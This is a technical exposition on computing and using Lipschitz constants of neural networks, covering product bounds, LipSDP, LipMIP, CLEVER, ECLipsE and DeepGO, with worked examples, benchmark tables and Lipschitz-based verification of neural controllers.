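For very wide networks without biases, it does not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that the Euclidean constant is, with high probability, within a fixed factor of

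√(d × ln(eL))

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8 but multiplies the product bound by about 11,600. The proof bounds how many units switch between active and inactive when the input moves slightly, so a bound on the slopes at a finite set of inputs gives a bound on the slopes everywhere.

The theorem requires a width of at least a constant times d × L⁶ × ln(eL). For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is 2.6 billion units per layer even if the constant is only 1. The theorem shows that exponential growth with depth is not a general property of random ReLU networks, but it does not cover networks of ordinary size. Dirksen and colleagues also treat networks with biases. For common distributions of the biases, their upper limit grows with the square root of depth, far slower than the product of layer norms.

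### The gap in trained networks

A network's steepness at any single input cannot exceed the true constant, so the greatest steepness found across many sampled inputs gives a lower bound for measuring the gap. When the network has only two input variables, sampling on a fine grid brings this bound close to the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks of different depths, with 20 units per layer, on a function of two variables.

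| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest point on a grid | Product ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increased from four layers to ten, the product of layer norms grew almost 600-fold, while the steepest measured slope grew less than threefold. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product was 4.5 million, about 42,000 times the steepest measured slope of 107.8. A grid search is impossible with 784 inputs, so the slopes came from a random search, which had missed the steepest points in the two-variable networks. The ratio therefore probably overstates how loose the product is.

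*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also compares calculated bounds with measured slopes for AlexNet and a deeper classifier, GoogLeNet. It attributes part of the gap between the two to multiplying separate norms, and suggests computing the norm of the combined layers instead.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with measured slopes in much larger networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the product bound was about 10²⁷ before training. The ratio of the bound to the steepest measured slope reached about 10⁴⁰, which is a factor of about 6 per layer if spread evenly over the 50 layers.

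Their slopes come from 200,000 training images, and a network could be steeper elsewhere. To check, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes for a smaller network, ResNet18, and measured the slope at a million blends of them. The slopes rose by less than a factor of 2. In a network with two inputs, the steepest slope was 135.8 among the training examples and 144.2 among a million points spread over the whole region, while the product bound was 389.1. These results make it likely that the measured slopes are nearly right for inputs that resemble the data, but they are much weaker evidence about arbitrary pixel patterns, which a global constant must also cover.

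Width affects the gap between the product of layer norms and the steepest slope less clearly than depth does, and a wide network need not have a looser bound than a narrow one. Khromov and Singh trained networks with hidden layers of 256 and 65,536 units on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST. In the narrower network, training multiplied the slope by 63 and the product by 66, so their ratio hardly changed. In the wider one, the slope grew 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, which made the bound relatively tighter. Across a finer range of widths, both quantities followed a double-descent pattern, in which networks far larger than the data require become smoother again.

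### A constant 1,000 times too large

A loose Lipschitz constant still gives a valid guarantee, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Suppose a classifier's margin is 2 and each score has a true constant of 10. The label then stays the same for every change to the input smaller than 2/(2 × 10) = 0.1 in Euclidean distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, this allows a change of 25 steps in one value, or of one step in each of about 650 values.

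If the only available bound is 10,000, the certified radius shrinks to 0.0001. Changing one pixel value by the smallest step changes the image by 0.0039, so the certificate covers no other image that an ordinary file can store. The network would need a margin of 2,000 to recover the radius of 0.1.

The same error also increases the number of tests needed, because tests must be 1,000 times closer together to give the same limits on the output at untested inputs. A function of one input then needs 1,000 times as many tests, and a function of three inputs needs a billion times as many.

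### The product bound as a training constraint

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound can be useful if training keeps it small from the start. Many different sets of weights compute almost the same function, and penalising the product during training favours those for which the bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant. The penalty is an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Training with interval bounds relies on a similar effect.

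They prove a simple case, in which a chain of square matrices, with no activations, must return every input unchanged. The product of the matrices' norms then reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Replacing the alternating layers from earlier with two identity layers would lower the product from 4 to 1 without changing the output.

Their training method minimises

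ordinary loss + μ × product bound

and regularly multiplies μ by the current bound divided by the desired one. The penalty therefore grows while the bound is too high and weakens when it is lower than necessary.

They also replace ReLU with an activation that turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes are −sin x and cos x, whose squares always add to 1, so a small change in x moves the pair by the same distance everywhere and no unit can become inactive. This activation also makes hidden cancellations visible in the weights. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always 0, but a product bound that ignores the shift by π gives 2. Written as A cos x + B sin x, the same function has A = B = 0, so the bound is also 0.

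Kuang and colleagues tested the method by training MNIST classifiers under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. They compared it with four ReLU architectures that satisfy such limits by construction, including Sandwich and CPL. The table gives the training loss for four of the limits.

| Limit | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
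| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 59.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The new method had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. With ordinary ReLUs, the penalty alone had a lower loss than all four rival methods at the three loosest limits, but at a limit of 10 its loss was about 11 times that of CPL. The penalty therefore does not make the product bound competitive for ReLU networks at strict limits, which matter most for certification. The differences in loss also had little practical effect in this test, since every method had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% at every limit.

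A second experiment gives better evidence of how tight the product bound is. It used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and limited the bound to 1 in a distance that the network learned. An autoencoder that reproduces two different images exactly preserves the distance between them, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1. If an autoencoder reconstructs images well under this limit, the bound therefore cannot be much larger than the true constant.

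With cosine and sine as the activation, the reconstruction error on the training images was 12 to 24% lower than with principal component analysis, the best method that uses only affine maps. With ReLU and the same penalty, the error was never lower than with principal component analysis, and it was 40% higher when the compressed image had 128 numbers. The penalty alone does not tighten the bound enough, and most of the gain in this experiment comes from using an activation that does not shrink small changes.

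## Computing tighter Lipschitz constants for trained networks

Several methods get closer to a network's true Lipschitz constant than the product bound does, but they need more computation. Some return an upper bound, which can support a proof of robustness. Others return a lower bound, which shows only that the network is at least that steep, or an estimate that may be too high or too low.

A small network shows how the methods differ:

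S(x) = A − B + C

where A = ReLU(2x − 0.5), B = ReLU(2x − 1.5) and C = ReLU(2x − 2.5). The part A − B is the network N from the section on interval bounds. S returns 0 up to x = 0.25, climbs with slope 2 to reach 1 at x = 0.75, stays at 1 until x = 1.25, and then climbs with slope 2 again. Its Lipschitz constant is 2. The weights into the three units are all 2, and the weights out of them are 1, −1 and 1, so the product bound is 2√3 × √3 = 6. S has only one input and one output, so all the usual distances agree and the methods' results are directly comparable.

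### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Three ReLUs have eight combinations of active and inactive units, but only four occur in S, because A switches on before B and B before C. Their slopes are 0, 2, 0 and 2. The maximum slope over all eight combinations would be 4, with A and C active and B inactive. Trying every combination is impractical for a large network, and computing the exact constant also requires finding out which combinations some input can produce.

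Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard, but this did not rule out a fast approximation. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of every ReLU network to within a factor of d^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. When d is 10,000 and c is 0.1, this factor is about 4,000. The result applies when the distance between inputs is either the sum of all changes or the largest single change. The exponential time hypothesis holds that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, has no algorithm faster than exponential.

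These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out good bounds for particular trained networks.

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which computes an upper bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance. It replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies, so any bound that follows from these inequalities also holds for the network.

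The inequality comes from a slope restriction. A straight line between any two points on the graph of ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by Δv, its output therefore changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, which means that

Δz × (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

In S, the input of every unit changes by 2Δx. Let Δa, Δb and Δc be the changes in A, B and C, so that the output changes by Δy = Δa − Δb + Δc. To prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ, LipSDP looks for multipliers t₁, t₂, t₃ ≥ 0 such that

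Δy² − ρΔx² + 2t₁Δa(2Δx − Δa) + 2t₂Δb(2Δx − Δb) + 2t₃Δc(2Δx − Δc) ≤ 0

for all values of Δx, Δa, Δb and Δc, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For changes that the network does produce, the last three terms are at least 0. The remaining part, Δy² − ρΔx², must then be at most 0, so Δy is at most √ρ times Δx in size.

The left side is quadratic in the changes, so a symmetric matrix can represent it. For any ReLU network with one hidden layer, this matrix has the blocks

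−ρI and W₀ᵀT in the top row,  
TW₀ and −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ in the bottom row,

where W₀ and W₁ are the weight matrices and T is a diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The inequality holds for all changes exactly when the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. LipSDP minimises ρ under this condition. Since ρ and T enter the matrix linearly, this is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem whose global minimum a solver can find.

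For S, the minimum is ρ = 16, with all three multipliers equal to 2. One can check this by hand. With u₁ = Δa − Δx, u₂ = Δb − Δx and u₃ = Δc − Δx, the left side of the inequality becomes

(Δx + u₁ − u₂ + u₃)² − 4(Δx² + u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

which is never positive, because the square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares. LipSDP therefore proves a constant of 4, which is better than the product bound of 6 but still twice the true value. It cannot rule out that A and C are active while B is inactive, because the biases do not appear in the matrix.

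Fazlyab and colleagues use a slope range of 0 to 1 for the sigmoid as well, although its steepest slope is 1/4. Using 0 to 1/4 instead divides the bound by 4 for every hidden layer, or by about a million for ten layers.

LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each neuron, as in the calculation above. LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster but usually less accurate.

#### A variant that returns false bounds

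Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more precise variant with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons. It assumes that the difference between two units' output changes lies between 0 and the difference between their input changes. This is false for ReLU. In the network N = A − B, moving x from 0.3 to 0.7 raises both units' inputs by 0.8, so under the assumption their outputs should change equally. But A rises by 0.8 and B stays at 0.

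This error can make the computed bound too small. In N, the inputs of A and B always change equally, so the variant treats A − B as fixed and computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 for N, but the true constant is 2.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, credit Pauli and colleagues with the published counterexamples and note that a diagonal T avoids them. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer therefore remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the bounds from their most precise variant almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the constant. That is no longer evidence of accuracy, since a false upper bound can also be close to a lower bound.

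### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one output on a bounded region. It solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and uses the same two distances as their hardness result.

On such a region, the Lipschitz constant is the largest size of the gradient. LipMIP describes the calculation of the gradient with linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables. For S on [0, 2], let a, b and c be 1 when the corresponding unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. The input of B, 2x − 1.5, lies between −1.5 and 2.5, so the inequalities

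2x − 1.5 ≤ 2.5b and 2x − 1.5 ≥ −1.5(1 − b)

force b to be 1 when B's input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Similar inequalities determine a and c. The slope is 2a − 2b + 2c, and the solver maximises its absolute value.

A solver typically begins by letting a, b and c take any values between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 3.2 here. It then tries b = 0 and b = 1 separately, and splits further where necessary. The combination a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 would require x to be both at most 0.75 and at least 1.25, so the solver rejects it and arrives at the exact constant, 2. In a deeper network, the gradient also involves products of real-valued variables and 0-or-1 variables, which a few more linear inequalities can represent.

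LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, though stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to handle the largest image classifiers, but researchers can test faster methods against its exact answers.

Computed slopes can be wrong where a ReLU's input is exactly 0. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Maximising over such slopes would give the wrong Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this cannot happen if the network is in "general position", which excludes coincidences such as two units switching at the same point of a one-dimensional input. Almost every choice of weights meets this condition.

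### Bounds on a small region

A faster way to get a local upper bound is to find which ReLUs cannot switch within a region, then bound the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes from each input to each output. Suppose x lies in [0.8, 1.0]. Interval arithmetic shows that the inputs of A and B are always positive there and that the input of C is always negative. The slope of S is therefore 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 throughout the region, so the local constant is 0.

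On [0.7, 1.3], A is always active and contributes a slope of 2, but B and C may each be active or inactive. B contributes a slope between −2 and 0, and C contributes one between 0 and 2, so the total lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is twice the true local constant. Splitting the region at 1.0 removes the error, because C is always inactive in the left half and B is always active in the right half, which gives a bound of 2 in both.

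In a deeper network, the method multiplies ranges of slopes from layer to layer. RecurJac (Zhang et al., 2019) computes upper and lower bounds on the Jacobian this way. Shi et al. (2022) used bound propagation to bound the local constant when distance is measured by the largest change in any single coordinate, and their approach can be combined with splitting the region.

Shrinking a region never raises its true local Lipschitz constant, because fewer pairs of inputs remain to compare. It also tends to make the computed bound more accurate, because more units have inputs that stay on one side of 0. When this is true of every unit, the bound is exact.

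### CLEVER's sampled slopes

Measuring the slope at randomly chosen inputs is much easier, but it gives only a lower bound, because the sample may miss the steepest part. S has slope 2 on the first tenth of [0.7, 1.2] and 0 on the rest, so ten random inputs all give a slope of 0 about 35% of the time.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced CLEVER in 2018 to correct for this. It draws the inputs in batches, records the largest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution from extreme-value theory to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the local constant, and dividing a classifier's margin by it gives an estimated safe distance.

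The fit relies on the sampled slopes being informative about the slopes elsewhere. Suppose a function on [0, 1] climbs from 0 to 1 over a millionth of the interval and is flat everywhere else. A sample of 10,000 random inputs will miss the climb 99% of the time. Every measured slope is then 0, and no fit to them can recover the true Lipschitz constant of a million. Fazlyab and colleagues note that sampling slopes scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound.

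Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that CLEVER can greatly overestimate robustness when a network hides its useful gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, a classifier might first round each pixel value to one of a few levels. Its slope is then 0 at almost every input, so CLEVER's estimate implies that no change can alter the label, even though a change that crosses a rounding threshold might. In a follow-up the same year, CLEVER's developers proposed replacing the rounding step's slope with that of a smooth approximation. This handles the example, but the result is still an estimate rather than a proven bound.

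### Solving LipSDP one layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix grows with the total number of neurons, but most of its entries are zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to replace the condition on the large matrix with an equivalent set of conditions on smaller ones.

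Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, process the layers in order instead. They start with the identity matrix M₀ = I and compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

for each hidden layer, where Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and Λᵢ its multipliers. Mᵢ contains everything about the earlier layers that the later calculations need. If every Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, the square of the bound is the spectral norm of WMᵢ⁻¹Wᵀ, with W the output layer's weights and Mᵢ the last of these matrices.

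This decomposition of LipSDP is exact, but the chosen multipliers are not always the best. ECLipsE finds each Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite program that depends on the next layer but not on later ones. ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula that doesn't depend on the next layer either. On S, which has only one hidden layer, ECLipsE solves the same problem as LipSDP and returns 4, while ECLipsE-Fast returns √20 (about 4.5).

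Passing Mᵢ from layer to layer is essential. Solving a separate condition for each layer gives the square of that layer's spectral norm, as ul Abdeen and colleagues show, and multiplying the results would only recover the product bound.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extended the method to local constants. At each layer, they bound each unit's input over the region and use these bounds to narrow the unit's slope range. For a ReLU that must be active, the range narrows from [0, 1] to exactly 1. On [0.8, 1.0], this fixes the slopes of all three units of S and gives the exact local constant of 0.

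#### Times and bounds on deep networks

Xu and Sivaranjani compared these methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs, mostly on a laptop. The local methods bounded the constant within a distance of 1 from a chosen input, while the others bounded it everywhere. The table shows results for the largest of their smaller networks, which uses ReLU activations, and the largest network overall, which uses ELU, a smoother alternative. "Accurate" and "closed-form" are two variants of ECLipsE-Gen-Local.

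| Method | Bound: 25 layers of 60 neurons | Time | Bound: 70 layers of 120 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 106,596 | Not reported | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | Not reported |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 (split) | 1,604 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.6 s |
| Local, accurate | 0.002 | 36 s | 4,764 | 1,431 s |
| Local, closed-form | 206 | 0.3 s | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 3.4 s |

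On the smaller network, LipSDP-Neuron's bound is about 13,000 times lower than the product bound. ECLipsE is almost ten times as fast, but its bound is four times as high. For the larger network, Xu and Sivaranjani had to split LipSDP-Neuron's problem into groups of ten layers, multiply the groups' constants, and use three processors in parallel.

The ECLipsE paper describes LipSDP's running time as exponential in depth, but its measurements suggest slower growth. With 60 neurons per layer, going from 10 layers to 20 multiplied LipSDP-Neuron's time by 7.6, which is close to cubic growth. The same change multiplied ECLipsE's time by 2.4.

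Several other methods failed at smaller sizes. SeqLip exceeded the ten-minute limit at 20 neurons per layer, and Combettes and Pesquet's formula, which has 2^ℓ terms, exceeded it at 20 layers. In the set of larger networks, GeoLIP crashed on the smallest, which had 30 layers of 60 neurons, and GLipSDP, another semidefinite method, took more than an hour on every network with more than 60 neurons per layer. LipDiff finished, but its bounds were higher than the product bound on networks with 50 or more layers.

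Xu and Sivaranjani report that on a network of 40 layers, the accurate local variant was more than 10⁷ times tighter than LipSDP-Neuron, although their tables give a ratio of about 8.6 million. Most of this gap probably reflects the difference between a local and a global constant. The random network is almost flat near the chosen input but may be steep elsewhere. For 15 layers of 10 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron gave a global bound of 8.3, while the accurate local variant gave a looser bound of 35 on the small region. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time can therefore lose more accuracy than local information gains.

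A test with shrinking regions gives clearer evidence of accuracy. On a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The accurate variant's bound was 938,000 for a radius of 1, about 85,000 for 1/5, and 0.009 for 1/25. For a radius of 1/3125 it was 0.00154, the same as the measured slope at the centre. That slope is a lower bound on the local constant, so the constant is 0.00154 to the precision given. The closed-form variant's bound was still about 600,000 at that radius, partly because its formula requires slope ranges that include 0 and so cannot use the fact that a unit is always active.

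These are random networks with only five inputs, and the largest has about a million weights. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, which they had trained to have small slopes. If L is a constant for all ten scores together, the label cannot change within a distance of margin/(√2 × L), as long as this distance stays inside the region where L is valid. With local constants at 20 test images, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with the product bound of 236. This gain is useful but far smaller than the factors for deep random networks, whose product bounds are much looser.

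The next table compares the methods' guarantees and costs. Its last two columns use Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 tests where these include the method.

| Method | Result | Distance | Largest network tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | Global upper bound | Euclidean | 25 × 60 whole, 70 × 120 split | 7 min, 27 min |
| LipMIP | Exact local constant | Sum or largest change | Not included | Exponential in the worst case |
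| Jacobian bounds | Local upper bound | Depends on method | Not included | Rises with the number of regions |
| CLEVER | Local estimate | Several | Not included | One gradient per sample |
| ECLipsE | Global upper bound | Euclidean | 70 × 120 | 13 min |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, accurate | Local upper bound | Euclidean | 70 × 120 | 24 min |

### Networks in feedback loops

A tighter constant can decide whether a proof about a control system succeeds. Suppose a network helps to control a system whose state x changes at each step to

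0.5x + 0.1S(x)

If S has Lipschitz constant at most K, each step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 0.5 + 0.1K. The product bound of 6 gives a factor of 1.1, which is too large to show that the runs converge. LipSDP's bound of 4 gives 0.9, so any two runs converge to each other.

This kind of argument, called a small-gain test, uses the size of the network's response but not its direction. If the next state is 0.9x − 0.1S(x), the test gives a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, even with the exact Lipschitz constant of 2 for S. But S never decreases as x increases, so the term −0.1S(x) can only reduce the effect of a change in x, and the true factor is at most 0.9.

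*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of this information without analysing the whole network at once. The method combines layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds with a stability condition that still includes how the network and the controlled system affect each other. The size of this condition depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the number of layers. It can be used to prove that any two runs converge and to bound how strongly disturbances affect the output, even when part of the controlled system is not known exactly.

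## Neural controllers verified on a finite grid

If a function's Lipschitz constant is known, a finite set of tests can bound its output at every input. If f has Lipschitz constant at most L, f is at least m at every tested point, and every input lies within h of a tested point, then f is at least m − Lh everywhere.

Suppose we want to prove that f is never negative on the unit square, where f has Lipschitz constant L = 10 and distance means the larger of the two coordinate changes. We divide the square into 50 × 50 cells of side 0.02 and evaluate f at the centre of each. Every input is within 0.01 of a centre, so if f is at least 0.1 at all 2,500 centres, it is at least 0.1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0 everywhere on the square.

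With the same spacing, a function of d inputs needs 50ᵈ tests.

| Inputs | Tests | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.125 seconds |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 784 | About 10¹³³² | About 10¹³¹⁸ years |

If every test returns exactly 0.1, no other arrangement of points can verify the region with fewer tests. Suppose some input p is more than 0.01 from every test. A function that equals 0.1 except for a dip of slope 10 around p could pass all the tests and still be negative at p. The cells of side 0.02 centred on the tests must therefore cover the whole region, which takes at least 50ᵈ tests.

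For d inputs, the number of tests is (L/2m)ᵈ. Halving the bound on L divides this number by 4 for two inputs and by 64 for six, so the methods of the previous section can greatly reduce the testing needed.

### DeepGO's choice of test points

A test that returns a higher value covers more of the region. With L = 10, a result of 1 proves that f is not negative within 0.1 of the test point, an area as large as 100 of the cells above. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, used this fact in their tool DeepGO. It finds the minimum and maximum of a network's output by Lipschitz optimization, which chooses each test point based on the results so far.

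Take a function w of one input with constant at most K, tested at a and b. From each test, w can fall with a slope of at most K. The two falling lines meet at

x = (a + b)/2 + (w(a) − w(b))/(2K)

at a height of (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2. No value between a and b can be lower than this, and x is the next point to test. After several tests, the lower bound looks like the teeth of a saw, and the method always tests at the lowest tooth.

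Suppose w(x) = |x − 0.3| on [0, 1], and we know only that K is at most 2. Tests at 0 and 1 return 0.3 and 0.7, so the lines meet at x = 0.4 and height −0.5. A test at 0.4 returns 0.1, and the next two, at 0.25 and 0.55, return 0.05 and 0.25. We now know the minimum lies between −0.075 and 0.05. To the right of 0.4 the lower bound is 0.025, so the next tests fall to the left, where the true minimum is.

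For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. Each test in the outer search fixes the first input and runs a complete search over the remaining ones. If the search over each input takes 20 tests, two inputs take 400 tests and eight take 25.6 billion.

On six two-input networks with between 100 and 1,000 neurons, DeepGO averaged about 5 seconds. SHERLOCK, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, averaged about 3 minutes, and Reluplex timed out on four of the six. Ruan and colleagues took the competitors' times from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful computer than they did.

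They also tested seven digit classifiers with up to 19 layers on 14 × 14 pixel images. In each analysis, 8 chosen pixels could take any values while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence in the correct label stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so no change to those 8 pixels could alter the label. In another case, the confidence could drop to 1.8%, and the search found an image that the network misclassified as an 8.

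The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs that vary, as Ruan and colleagues stress, but their claim that it does not depend on the number of neurons is only partly true. Each test takes longer on a larger network, and a deeper network usually has a larger bound K. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also names the number of varying inputs as DeepGO's main restriction.

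DeepGO can also estimate K during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring tests by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. But a real search stops after finitely many tests and, like CLEVER's sampling, can miss the steepest part, so the result is a proof only if K comes from a proved bound. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) shares this weakness because it uses the same estimate.

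### Certificates for feedback loops

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action. A small error at one step can grow over many steps, so bounding the controller's output is not enough to show that the system behaves well. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues instead trained a second network, V, as a certificate.

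V assigns a nonnegative number to each state. Outside a target region, this number must fall on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step. It cannot keep falling forever, so the system reaches the target region with probability 1. The expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε, where x₀ is the starting state. For V(x₀) = 5 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 500 steps. The method assumes that the system cannot leave the target region after entering it.

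To check that V falls at every state, Lechner and colleagues test a grid and combine three Lipschitz constants, L_π for the controller, L_f for the system's dynamics and L_V for the certificate. They measure distance by the sum of the coordinate changes. Suppose a state is at distance τ from the nearest grid point. Then:

- The controller's action differs by at most L_π τ.
- The state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ, so the next state differs by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
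- The value of V at the next state differs by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
- The value of V at the current state differs by at most L_V τ.

The drop in V therefore changes by at most Kτ, where

K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1)

If V falls on average by more than Kτ at every grid point, it falls on average everywhere outside the target. With L_π = 3, L_f = 1 and L_V = 2, K is 10, so a grid with τ = 0.01 requires an average drop of more than 0.1 at each point. These are the same numbers as in the unit square example.

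The average is over random disturbances, and sampling them would give only an estimate. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells, uses interval arithmetic to find the highest next value of V in each cell, and weights these values by the cells' probabilities.

If a grid point fails the check, training continues with more samples from that point, and the verifier runs again. Training also penalises certificates with large Lipschitz constants. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) keeps this penalty because smaller constants let the verifier use a coarser grid. Ul Abdeen and colleagues can impose a certified limit on a network's Lipschitz constant during training.

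Lechner and colleagues verified neural controllers with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs each for two systems, both with two state variables. For a simple linear system with limited control actions, the grid spacing τ was 0.002 and the whole procedure took 559 seconds. For a pendulum, τ was 0.01 and the procedure took 176 seconds. Judging by the area outside the target, the grids need at least 52,500 and 2,100 points, respectively.

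### Steep certificates for high probabilities

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) extends the method to systems that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. A proof that this happens with probability at least p requires V to be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. V must still fall on average until the system reaches the target. For p = 0.99, the system can become unsafe only if V rises from at most 1 to at least 100. Because V falls on average, the probability of such a rise before the system reaches the target is at most 1%.

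Within a three-hour limit, the method proved probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. Another experiment started from poorly trained controllers. The method failed on all three tasks when the controllers were kept fixed, but succeeded on two when training could adjust the controller along with the certificate. Much of the method's success therefore comes from producing controllers that are easy to verify.

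Higher probabilities require much steeper certificates. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues consider a linear system whose starting and unsafe regions are 1.15 apart. Proving a probability of 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 to a million over this distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 870,000. They instead train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so the minimum constant is about 12.

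Bounding the logarithm of the certificate also allows a coarser grid. If the logarithm changes by at most Kτ, the certificate changes by at most a factor of e^(Kτ). The older check subtracts the same amount everywhere, based on the steepest part of the certificate. Suppose p = 0.9999, K = 20 for the logarithm and τ = 0.001. At a state where the logarithm is 5, the certificate is 148.4. The older check subtracts 200, which leaves a negative limit that no positive certificate can meet. The new check divides by e^0.02, which leaves a limit of 145.5. To match that limit, the older check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each direction, or over 3,600 times as many points for two state variables.

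Badings and colleagues also tighten the global constants of the two networks by weighting each neuron according to its effect on the output. Consider

ReLU(4x − y) + 2 ReLU(−x + y)

If distance is measured as the sum of the changes, the product bound is 5 × 2 = 10. The first ReLU has half as much effect on the output as the second, so changes in it can be given half the weight. This lowers the first layer's constant from 5 to 3 and the product to 6. Using this weighting in Combettes and Pesquet's formula gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4. This bound is exact because the slope in x is 4 wherever only the first ReLU is active.

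This calculation takes 0.2 seconds for the paper's networks. LipBaB, a solver that can eventually find the exact Lipschitz constant, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound. The verifier also refines a grid cell only if the cell fails the check and its centre does not disprove the certificate.

The table compares the full method with a version without logarithms or tighter constants. It gives the highest probability that each version proved and the average time. Each run had a 30-minute limit, and a result counts only if at least eight of ten runs succeeded.

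| Task | State variables | Without the improvements | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9%, 699 s | 99.9999%, 42 s |
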